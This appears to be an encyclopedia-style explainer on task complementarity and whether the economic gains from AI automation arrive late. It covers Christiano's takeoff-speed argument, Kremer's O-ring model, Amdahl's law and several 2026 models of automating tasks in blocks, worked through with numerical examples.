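# Task complementarity and whether the economic value of automation arrives late

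## The claim and the argument it answers

Task complementarity means that the steps of making something depend on one another, so speeding up one step is worth little unless the others speed up too. Economists use the idea to estimate what a firm or a country gains when machines take over part of its work. In debates about artificial intelligence, it supports the forecast that AI could do a large share of the world's work while economic growth still looks ordinary, because most of the gains would arrive when machines take over the last steps that need people.

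*The Beautiful Bottleneck*, an essay on how hard it is to automate work from end to end, illustrates the pattern with a chain of physiotherapy clinics that gets ChatGPT to write its advertising and lets the copywriter go. The marketer who coordinates the advertising then becomes the bottleneck, followed by the office assistant who takes over from her, and so on until only the physiotherapists remain. Patients come for the treatment, and a physiotherapist can treat only so many people in a day. Once the physiotherapists' days are full, better office software cannot raise that number. If machines could also give the treatment, the chain could grow as fast as it could buy machines and find patients.

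Backloaded value is the name for economic gains that arrive in this way, mostly near the end of the automation of a process.

### Terms

A task is one unit of work within a production process, done by a person or a machine. Two tasks are complements when doing more of one raises the value of the other and neither can easily replace the other. For example, treating a patient and keeping the records that treatment requires are complements. Two tasks are substitutes when one can replace the other, as when a text message replaces a phone call to remind a patient of an appointment.

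Most pairs of tasks fall somewhere between these cases. Economists place them on a scale with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that output falls to zero without it, and the supply of each task sets a ceiling on output that no amount of the other can raise. In this range, when one task becomes cheaper, buyers use more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of total cost shrinks. As machines make some tasks cheaper, the work that people still do therefore takes up more of the budget.

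Partial automation means machines do some tasks in a process and people must still do the rest, while full automation means machines do every task. A bottleneck task is one that people still do and that limits total output; some economists call it a "weak link".

Suppose a physiotherapist at the clinic spends four hours a day treating eight patients and another four hours on paperwork. Software that does all the paperwork would let her treat sixteen patients a day. Making the software a thousand times faster would not increase that number, because she would already be spending the whole day treating patients. If a receptionist had been doing the paperwork, the same software would have saved the clinic a salary but added no patients. Automating one of the two tasks can therefore leave output unchanged, double it, or do anything in between, depending on how the clinic uses the freed hours.

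It also depends on whether more patients want treatment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, workers could spend the whole day on the remaining tenth and become far more productive. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, suggests that lawyers in that position might instead have less work, and clients would need fewer lawyers.

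Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after adjusting for price changes, and world output is the total GDP of all countries. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a doubling time for world output of about 25 years, or about 2.8 per cent growth a year.

### Christiano's argument from profitable weaker AI

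In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. Many people in his field pictured an abrupt takeoff, in which the world would look much as it did in 2018 until one project gained a decisive lead. Christiano thought weaker AI would already have changed the world radically by then.

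He starts by observing that, for most things people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full version. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. So slightly less capable AI should appear before AI that can transform the world.

His next premise is that this slightly weaker AI would be nearly as useful, and would therefore make a great deal of money. He argued that if a company can raise some sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have justified raising half that sum to train a system that would merely transform the economy. The owner would have collected six months of enormous profits, and investors who saw such an opportunity would soon take it.

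Firms then have to put the system to use. Christiano accepted that existing AI was slow to deploy, but expected very powerful AI to be fast. He expected systems of intermediate power to take an intermediate length of time, and so to have some of their effect before the strongest systems arrived. Growth would rise visibly before then. AI strong enough to produce growth of, say, 50 per cent a year would come before AI strong enough to double the economy in a year, and he thought the gap was likely to be years.

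The counterevidence Christiano took most seriously was that humans have much more power over the world than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. If AI slightly below the human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would earn little and give no warning. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. He also conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to his rule. The profitability argument is that weaker AI will be profitable, so it will be deployed and produce visible growth.

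### The output-doubling criterion

Christiano also proposed a test for his prediction. Takeoff counts as slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". A parallel condition is that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any economy that never shrinks would pass, since a year of doubling always lies inside a four-year span in which output at least doubles.

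Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. The parallel condition corresponds to about 9 and 41 per cent. Even the four-year doubling requires the world economy to grow nearly seven times as fast as it does now for four years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in work for the research group AI Impacts, looked for earlier breaks in this pattern, meaning periods when world output doubled before it had ever doubled within four times as many years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for such remote times rest on little evidence. If they are roughly right, a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be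 the first such break in five thousand years, which is a reason for caution about predicting one but not proof that it won't happen.

The word "slow" is confusing here. Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate under those definitions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, adds that Christiano meant a smooth rise, and that a smooth rise could well end at an earlier date than an abrupt one.

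The test also measures output rather than what AI is able to do. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead measured takeoff by ability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Complementarity can make the two measures give different results. AI might take ten years to go from 20 to 100 per cent, a gradual takeoff by Davidson's measure, while output barely changed for most of that time and then doubled within a year.

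### The step in dispute

Someone who expects most of the value of automation to arrive late can accept much of Christiano's argument: weaker AI may well come first, investors may pay for it and firms may adopt it. They dispute the inference from "AI can do most tasks" to "output rises a lot".

A common way of estimating AI's effect on a job assumes that automating one task does not affect the productivity of another. The economist Imas describes the method in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Researchers break a job into tasks using a catalogue such as O*NET, a US database of occupations, judge how many of the tasks AI could do or improve, and take the weighted average as the effect on the job. The method has been useful for mapping where AI might reach, but Imas considers its assumption almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. When tasks are complements, the total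 effect can be far from the sum of the effects on individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model growth under automation, find that the tasks left to slowly improving human labour limit output even when fast-improving machines do most of the others.

Large early profits from automation would not settle whether its economic value arrives late. A clinic has good reason to buy software that saves a receptionist's salary, and a company that sells it to every clinic may become rich. But the country still gets the same number of treatments, plus whatever the receptionist produces in her next job.

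Christiano had considered a version of this objection in 2018. He argued that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their departure cannot raise it much. By this reasoning, a machine as good as a physiotherapist would come after less capable tools, such as an exercise programme that watches the patient through a camera or a device that handles only simple injuries. Clinics would use these wherever human hours ran short, and the number of treatments would multiply well before the last physiotherapist left.

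Much therefore turns on whether a poorly done version of the last human task is worth having. Where patients will accept a treatment that is 80 per cent as good at a tenth of the price, Christiano's reply works and output climbs by degrees. It fails where a slightly botched step ruins the product, as in the O-ring model of the economist Michael Kremer, since a machine that is almost good enough is then no use and people stay in place until a good one arrives. Both kinds of task exist, and the 2018 argument does not establish which kind will be the last to go. (Some of Christiano's critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky among them, expect ordinary growth until late for other reasons, such as regulation.)

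### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of backloaded value often run together three claims that could be true or false independently.

The most modest claim is that partial automation adds little to the output of a process. A study can test this claim about the size of the gain by comparing what a team produces before and after it gets a tool that does part of the work. The claim does not imply that gains arrive suddenly. For example, software that took over the physiotherapist's paperwork a few minutes at a time would gradually raise the number of patients treated, up to the limit set by the remaining work.

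A stronger claim is that gains within one process come in jumps. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, contains a model with this result. In the model, workers get better at one task by doing related ones, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with tasks it cannot. When machines become able to do the first few tasks in such a cluster, output therefore changes little or not at all. It rises more once machines can do the rest, because using them for the whole cluster is then worthwhile. Evidence for this claim would have to show when gains arrive as well as how large they are.

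The third claim, that the whole economy would jump at once, does not follow from jumps in single processes. An economy contains an enormous number of processes, and if they become fully automated in different years, the many small jumps add up to fairly smooth growth. Each jump may be hard to see. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, remarks that another doubling of agricultural productivity would barely register in GDP. Farming feeds everyone, but it accounts for a small share of spending in a rich country.

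Spending shares also limit the effect of larger changes. Suppose households spend half their money on things that AI makes much cheaper and half on things it hardly affects. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same basket of goods costs 45 per cent less. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just under 50 per cent less. Even a huge further advance in the automated half therefore adds little, and output can take off only when the other half gets cheaper too.

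A jump in the whole economy would require many processes to lose their last bottleneck at about the same time. That could happen if one advance in AI supplied the missing step in all of them, or if industries depended on each other so heavily that a few that still had bottlenecks held back the rest. Machines would not have to do every job. Restrepo (2025), in a theoretical study of growth after AI can do all economically valuable work, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from nonessential accessory work. As computing power expands in his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some accessory work to people permanently.

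### Growth statistics as a warning

Governments, companies and researchers want to know in advance if AI is about to transform the world, and GDP is among the figures they already watch. If the profitability argument is right, GDP would give a clear warning, because world growth would rise from about 3 per cent to 19 per cent or more before AI reached its full strength. Governments would then have a few years to learn from early failures and pass laws. If value is backloaded across the whole economy, GDP growth could look normal until shortly before takeoff.

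Alexander concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should put less effort into getting every technical detail of AI safety right beforehand, and more into being able to steer government and corporate policy as the new technologies arrive.

On Christiano's view, a year of 3 per cent growth is evidence that takeoff is still some way off. Under economy-wide backloading it is almost no evidence, since growth would look like that both decades before takeoff and a year before it. Judging how near takeoff is would then require looking at which tasks in production still need people and how soon machines might do them.

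## Models of a single production process

A firm's gain from automating most of a process depends on how the tasks combine and where the freed workers go. In one simple model the qualities of the tasks multiply, and in another every unit of output needs a fixed amount of work on each task. Neither model on its own implies that most of the gains arrive only when the last task is automated, though people often cite both to explain why gains from automation should arrive late.

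### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after the 1986 Challenger accident. The space shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather had hardened the rubber O-rings that sealed one of its booster rockets. Kremer also gives milder examples: clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

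In the model, a product takes n tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once he has done his task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly, or someone who always leaves a flaw that costs 5 per cent of the value. Workers make mistakes independently of one another, so their qualities multiply:

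output = Kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here K is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Within the process, a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot do the job of a good one. But the firm can run as many copies of the whole process as it can staff.

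Kremer built the model to explain differences in pay and productivity, above all between rich and poor countries. Small differences in skill compound across tasks, so in a ten-task process, workers with a q of 0.95 produce 72 per cent more than workers with a q of 0.90, although each is less than 6 per cent better. Firms also give more equipment to workers who waste less of it, which widens the gap to about 125 per cent if α is one third. The gaps Kremer wanted to explain were much larger. Income per head in the United States was twenty times that in Bangladesh, even after adjusting for prices. He cites Gregory Clark's finding that a cotton worker in New England in the early twentieth century did as much work as nearly six in India or China, on the same equipment.

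The model also explains why skilled people work together. Suppose a product has two tasks, and the available workers are two people with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. If workers with the same q are paired, the two pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. Mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. A firm that already has one good worker therefore gains more from hiring a second than other firms would, and will outbid them for her. Kremer thought this could be why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

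Bottlenecks sharply reduce output in such a process. Kremer calculates that halving the quality of work in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 per cent. The reward for skill in every other task falls by the same proportion, so people in those jobs have less reason to train.

In the 1993 model, capital helps the process as a whole and people still do all n tasks, so the model cannot predict what workers would do after a machine replaced them at some tasks. Autor (2015) applied the idea to automation in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps left to people become more valuable. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have since added automation to the model itself.

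Kremer also acknowledged that some work does not fit his assumption that numbers cannot substitute for quality. An airliner has a second pilot in case the first one fails. If failures can be detected and the task repeated, two independent attempts that each have a 0.9 probability of success give a combined probability of 0.99. Checking and repetition can therefore make a process much more reliable than the formula suggests.

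### Ten tasks whose qualities multiply

Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and people do each at 0.9 quality, where 1 is perfect. Ignoring capital, output is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35 of its maximum. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly and people still do the tenth at 0.9, output rises to 0.90 of its maximum.

Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, each task that machines perfect raises output by 11 per cent, whether it is the first or the last. A firm that automated one task a year would grow by 11 per cent every year for ten years. In units of product, the gain rises from 0.04 for the first task to 0.10 for the last, which illustrates Autor's point that the remaining tasks become more valuable as the others improve. Even so, about 85 per cent of the total gain has arrived by the time nine of the ten tasks are done, so most of the value does not depend on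 automating the last one.

By contrast, an AI working alone that scores 0.99 on nine tasks and 0.1 on the tenth produces an output of 0.09, about a quarter of the all-human team's output. Raising its score on the tenth task to 0.99 lifts output to 0.90, almost ten times as much.

This tenfold rise comes from the large improvement in the tenth task. Output would have risen by the same factor if developers had solved that task first. The rise comes last only if developers solve the AI's weakest task last, which is plausible because they usually solve easier problems sooner.

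But the firm could give the tenth task to a person. With the AI on nine tasks and a human scoring 0.9 on the tenth, output is 0.82, more than twice what people produced by themselves. When the AI later reaches 0.99 on the tenth task, output rises by only 10 per cent, to 0.90. The same improvement in AI would raise output tenfold if people could not help. Christiano's reply, that people will be adding only modestly to output by the time AI replaces them, holds when people can do the tenth task.

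Output can also rise steeply if an AI improves at every step at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step job in which one error spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent the same calculation gives about 90 per cent.

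Human checking smooths this rise too. Suppose a person steps in whenever the chance of an error-free stretch is about to fall below 80 per cent. By Liang's formula, she has to check after every 4 steps at 95 per cent reliability per step, every 22 at 99 per cent and every 223 at 99.9 per cent. A 100-step job therefore needs 25 checks, then about 5, then none before the end. The supervised AI needs less and less of her time over a range in which an unsupervised one would go from nearly useless to mostly reliable.

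### Ten tasks in fixed proportions

The amount of human work matters as well as its quality. Suppose everyone works perfectly and each unit of the product takes one hour of work on each of ten tasks, so ten workers make one unit an hour. Suppose also that machines do the automated tasks instantly and at no cost, and that the workers they free can do any of the remaining tasks.

When machines do k of the ten tasks, a unit needs 10 − k hours of human work, so the same ten workers make 10/(10 − k) units an hour. That is 1.11 units with one task automated, 2 with five, 5 with eight and 10 with nine. Once machines do all ten tasks, human labour no longer limits output.

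In this model, automating the later steps adds more to output, even in percentage terms. Automating the first step raises output by 11 per cent, and automating the ninth doubles it. But output has already doubled by the time half the steps are automated.

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on many processors working in parallel instead of one fast processor. He observed that about 40 per cent of instructions were for managing data, and that these seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised system might halve that share, but probably could not cut it by two thirds. The remainder would still limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors it had.

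Amdahl's paper contains no equations. In the modern form of his law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), so speeding up 90 per cent of the work can make the job at most ten times faster. Liang applies the formula to people working with AI, treating the share of decisions too new for the AI to make without human guidance as the part that cannot speed up.

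*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula so that each part can speed up by a different factor. In the ten-task process, making nine tasks ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster. Making them a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup to 9.2, and a thousand times faster raises it to 9.9. With the nine tasks at a hundred times their original speed, doubling the speed of the person on the tenth raises the overall speedup from 9.2 to 16.9. At that stage, a tool that helps the remaining worker is worth far more than faster machines for the other nine tasks.

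The last task can also be automated gradually. If machines take over half of it, each unit needs only half an hour of human work and the ten workers make 20 units an hour. If machines take over nine tenths of it, the workers make 100. Output keeps rising as the human part of the task shrinks, provided people can spend all their time on what remains.

These figures are upper limits because dividing work adds overhead. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares how long one agent and teams of several took to finish the same work, and reports a similar shortfall. Teams gained the most speed on tasks that split into independent parts and almost none on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on the tasks that split well, the speedup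 was clearly below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

In another respect the limits may be too low, because they assume that the firm keeps making the same product. Liang notes a reply known as Gustafson's law, that people can use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. If an architect must spend a day with each client, faster drawing software won't let her design more houses, but she can compare fifty plans for each house instead of two, and the result may be better.

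### Freed workers who cannot move

The tenfold gain from automating nine tasks depends on the nine displaced workers moving to the tenth. Suppose instead that each of the ten workers knows only his own task. When machines replace nine of them, the last worker still finishes one task an hour, so the process makes one unit an hour, as before. The firm saves wages but produces no more. Once machines do the tenth task too, output can jump to the limit set by equipment, materials and demand.

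Most workplaces lie in between. If a share m of the freed workers can move and they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, output is 1 + mk/(10 − k) units an hour.

| Tasks automated | All freed workers can move | Half can move | One in ten can move | None can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 10 | No labour limit | No labour limit | No labour limit | No labour limit |

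Even if only half of the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, output is up by half when machines do five tasks. The gains stay small until the last tasks are automated only if almost none of the freed workers can move.

Hiring new workers for the last task works as well as retraining existing ones, and a firm that has saved nine wages could hire nine more people if it can find them. Output therefore stays flat only when people who can do that task are also scarce outside the firm, or when a rule or physical limit stops the firm from adding them. Schools can train many more people for a well-paid task over thirty years but can do little in two, so very rapid automation would leave more processes near the right-hand side of the table.

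Bank tellers did move to other tasks. Autor reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, partly because of deregulation. With less cash to handle, tellers spent more time selling loans, credit cards and other services. Autor contrasts them with a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator.

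An airline pilot whom automation leaves with little to do for six hours cannot use that time to fly another plane. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that one pilot could fly long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, because cockpit automation is already good enough. For now, according to EASA, two pilots always fly the aircraft together in normal commercial operations.

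EASA had been studying smaller crews since 2021. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. It wanted more research and new technology before going further. Until the rules change, a better autopilot makes pilots' work easier but doesn't let them make more flights. If regulators allowed a single pilot for the whole flight, the same pilots could crew about twice as many flights. With pilotless aircraft, the number of pilots would no longer limit the number of flights.

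### A last task that takes time or a fixed input

Some tasks would hold up production even if every worker freed by automation could help with them. In Liang's example, an AI might design a perfect drug in seconds, but clinical trials would still take years.

Suppose designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. If design were instant, the drug would reach patients after six years instead of ten, and they would gain nothing from the faster design until then. Further improvements in design could not shorten the wait. Automating the work of running a trial would not help much either if most of the six years are spent waiting to see what happens to the participants.

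A long wait does not necessarily limit how many drugs arrive each year, though. With enough money, hospitals and volunteers, companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, and six years later ten times as many could reach the market. The wait would only delay this increase, whereas a shortage of volunteers would limit its size.

In Kremer's account of Rembrandt's studio, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. Machines could have freed the assistants by doing their work, but could not have given the studio more of Rembrandt's time. If he was already painting faces and hands all day, the studio would not have finished any more pictures.

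Kremer used the example of a studio to explain why the best workers do the final stage when tasks are done in sequence. A mistake at that stage spoils everything others have already put into the product.

### Production without people

A human worker can also limit a process simply by having to be there. US rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, with a 30-minute break after eight hours, and then require 10 hours of rest. Software that helps with steering may make the journey easier and safer, but the truck still has to stop when the driver's hours run out.

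Aurora, a US company, runs driverless trucks on a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, says the trip takes about 15 hours. A lone driver who needed the same 15 hours at the wheel would take about 25 and a half hours under the rules on rest. Most of the time saving comes only when nobody on board needs to rest.

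The ten-task example with an AI working alone describes the same kind of process. A driverless truck that drives well on highways but cannot handle the streets at either end is of little use unless people take over there. John Dixon, a driver quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless semi-trucks begin 1,000-mile runs between Phoenix and Texas*, doubted that the trucks could reach many of the places where he delivers. Aurora says its system can drive on surface streets as well as highways.

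Imas expects trucking to be easier to automate completely than most office jobs, because long-haul drivers mainly drive and other people handle loading and logistics. Self-driving trucking is still a small business. Jacobs reports that Aurora had 30 self-driving trucks, 10 of them fully driverless. Many still carried an observer because truck manufacturers required one. The company had $3 million in revenue in 2025 and lost $816 million.

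Production of Aurora's driverless trucks may soon grow. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported in July that Roush, which builds the trucks with Aurora's equipment, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026) noted in October that some autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver.

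Removing the driver also raises output by only a limited amount. Under the rules, a lone driver can drive for 11 of every 21.5 hours, so a truck that never had to stop could cover about twice the distance. Further growth would require more trucks, roads and freight.

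## Models in which tasks are automated in blocks

In three economic models from 2026, a firm has reasons to wait and then automate several tasks together, whereas a firm that judges each task separately would automate them one at a time, as machines become good enough. Automation can free time that improves the rest of the work, people can learn one task by doing another, and a single check can cover a whole run of AI work. In each model, better AI can change little for a while and then bring rapid gains, but this does not always mean that most of the value comes at the end.

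### Freed time that improves the remaining work

Freed workers made more of the same product in the ten-task examples, but in the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) they make a better product. Task qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model, and each worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks. When a machine takes over a task, she spreads her time over the others and does them better. Gans's essay for EIG gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation.

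Suppose a lawyer has eight hours for a case with four tasks: reviewing documents, researching the law, drafting and planning strategy. If she spends h hours on a task, its quality is h/(h + 1), so two hours give 0.67 and eight hours give 0.89. A machine does its task perfectly but costs a fifth of what a perfect result is worth.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Value of the result | Rise from the row above | Left after paying for machines |
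|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 39% | 0.29 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 13% | 0.20 |

A machine that perfects one task adds more value when the other tasks are also done well. A firm could therefore lose money by buying one machine but profit substantially by buying three, so its best choice can be either no machines or several.

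Smooth progress can therefore lead to a sudden change in what firms do. Suppose no machine can plan strategy yet, and the machines for the other three tasks work at a quality of 0.96 for the same price. The firm then does best with no machines. At 0.97 it does best with all three, and the value of the result jumps from 0.20 to 0.81. But what is left after paying for the machines rises only from 0.20 to 0.21, because a firm switches at about the point where the two arrangements are equally profitable. The country also gains little at the switch if the machines cost nearly as much to make and run as they sell for, but it gains much more if most of the price is profit for the AI company.

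Pay can rise while people still do some of the tasks. If firms compete for lawyers, a lawyer's pay can approach what is left after paying for the machines. That amount rises from 0.20 without machines to 0.29 with three perfect ones. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, forecasts based on the average exposure of a job's tasks overstate how many workers machines will displace.

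Her higher pay may not last. Once a machine can also plan strategy at the same price, the firm has 0.20 left without her, so she is worth hiring only if she costs less than 0.09. Gans writes for EIG that the effect on wages is harder to predict when full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more just as the firm's alternative to her improves.

Gans and Goldfarb show that, in general, automating one task changes the return to automating others, which could favour either early or late tasks. In the lawyer's case it favours the early ones. Each task automated brings a smaller percentage gain than the one before, and 86 per cent of the total improvement has arrived by the time machines do three of the four tasks. As the lawyer's list of tasks gets shorter, she does each one better, so a machine has less to improve. When she hands over the last task, she has no other task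 on which to spend the freed time. This pattern holds whenever the tasks are alike, machines are equally good at all of them, and each extra hour on a task improves it by a smaller percentage than the hour before. The model can therefore explain sudden adoption without implying that value arrives late.

It also depends on extra time making the work better. A lawyer who handles simple house sales may gain nothing from spending eight hours on a task that takes two. She would take on more clients instead, and the fixed-proportions arithmetic would apply again.

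### Skills learned by doing related tasks

In Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, the time freed by automating a task is worth less if doing that task gave the worker practice for other tasks. Trammell suggests that such learning may be why employers usually hire people for whole jobs instead of paying for tasks one by one. He calls a cluster of tasks strongly linked in this way a workflow.

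Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes the example of a programmer who spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and four debugging it. An AI system learns to write the code but cannot debug it. If she is half as productive at debugging code she did not write, debugging now takes her all eight hours, and the AI saves her no time.

Suppose the AI then learns to do half the debugging. The half left to her takes four hours, so she can produce twice as much in a day. Her output is unchanged when the AI can do half the original work and only doubles when it can do three quarters. If her debugging had not depended on writing the code, output would have doubled at the first stage and quadrupled at the second. In both cases, her time stops limiting output once the AI can do everything.

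If the programmer were less than half as productive when debugging code she hadn't written, she would keep writing the code herself, even though the AI could write it just as well. The AI would then do much better on a test of coding ability, but the company's output would stay the same. At 80 per cent of her usual productivity, she would need five hours to debug the AI's code, and using the AI would save her three hours a day.

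After the flat stretch, her output climbs steadily if the AI takes over debugging a little at a time, because she needs fewer hours after each step. Her output jumps only if the AI learns to debug all at once or in large pieces.

The argument requires that she cannot easily get the same understanding another way. If she can learn nearly as much by reading the AI's code or asking the AI to explain its choices, she loses little by not writing the code herself. Trammell found support for his view in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin.

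Machines could also learn from their own and each other's experience, in which case Trammell expects automating two jobs to have more than twice the effect of automating one. The argument then extends beyond a single process, because experience gained in one industry might help to automate another.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study how fast automation spreads when data from one task helps machines with others. When tasks are complements, the share of tasks automated in their simulations rises roughly with the logarithm of time. If it rose by ten percentage points between year 1 and year 10, the next ten points would take until year 100. Letting machines draw on data from more kinds of task hardly changes this pace, because the economy already keeps data balanced across tasks. Making shared data more useful gives automation a single boost, after which it continues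 at the old pace. These results and Trammell's could both be right, because his are about how much output rises when machines take over tasks, rather than how quickly they do so. If they are, the gains he expects from the later tasks would take a very long time to arrive.

### One check for a whole chain

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a process in which every task is necessary and the order is fixed. (They call these units "steps" and use "task" for a group of steps that a worker handles together.) A person can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again until it succeeds. The firm can also let the AI do several consecutive tasks, called a chain, while a person checks only the final output.

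In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The AI could do the three middle tasks, leaving her to check the report. An error in any of the three spoils the result, as in Liang's 100-step job. If the AI succeeds at each task 70 per cent of the time, it gets all three right 34 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per task, that rises to 86 per cent.

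Suppose each of the three tasks takes her an hour by hand, and checking any output also takes an hour. At 70 per cent reliability, she has to check 2.9 reports on average to get a good one, so she saves almost no time. At 95 per cent, she needs about 1.2 hours instead of three. If she checked after every task instead, she would need 3.2 hours even at 95 per cent reliability, which is more than doing the work by hand.

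Because one check covers the whole chain, a firm may give the AI a task that people do better. Demirer and colleagues describe three neighbouring tasks, and the AI succeeds at the middle one only 30 per cent of the time. On its own, that task takes less working time by hand. But assigning each task separately to a person or the AI, whichever requires less working time, takes 35.4 units in total, while having the AI do all three as a chain takes 15.6. Stopping the chain for a human would add another check or more manual work, which in this case would take more time than the extra failures.

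The order of the tasks matters for the same reason. In another of their examples, two tasks suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the suitable and unsuitable tasks alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable tasks are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 units. A score that counts how many tasks AI can do would be the same in both cases.

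To show how gains arrive as AI improves, the researchers give each task a difficulty, d. An AI of quality α, where 1 is perfect, succeeds at the task with probability αᵈ. In their example, a hard task (d = 11) that takes six hours by hand is followed by an easy task (d = 1) that takes eight. Checking the easy task, or a chain that ends with it, takes four hours.

Until α reaches 0.50, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 hours. Between 0.50 and about 0.92, the AI does only the easy task, and the time falls slowly to 10.3 hours. Above 0.92, the firm chains the two tasks, and the time drops to 7.4 hours at 0.95 and 4 hours at 1. Raising α from 0.90 to 0.92 saves about six minutes, while raising it from 0.93 to 0.95 saves more than two hours.

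Almost two thirds of the possible saving comes after α passes 0.92, so value is backloaded in this example. The value of the next improvement in AI changes abruptly at the threshold, but the cost does not suddenly drop there, since the firm starts to chain when both arrangements take the same time. Demirer and colleagues prove that the benefit of better AI shrinks between thresholds and generally jumps at them. They offer this to explain why firms spend heavily on AI before they see much return, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

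In the model, a person still checks the end of every chain, however good the AI becomes. In the two-task example, the four hours of checking limit the rise in output per worker to 3.5 times. The model therefore covers partial automation but not the effect of removing the last human from the process.

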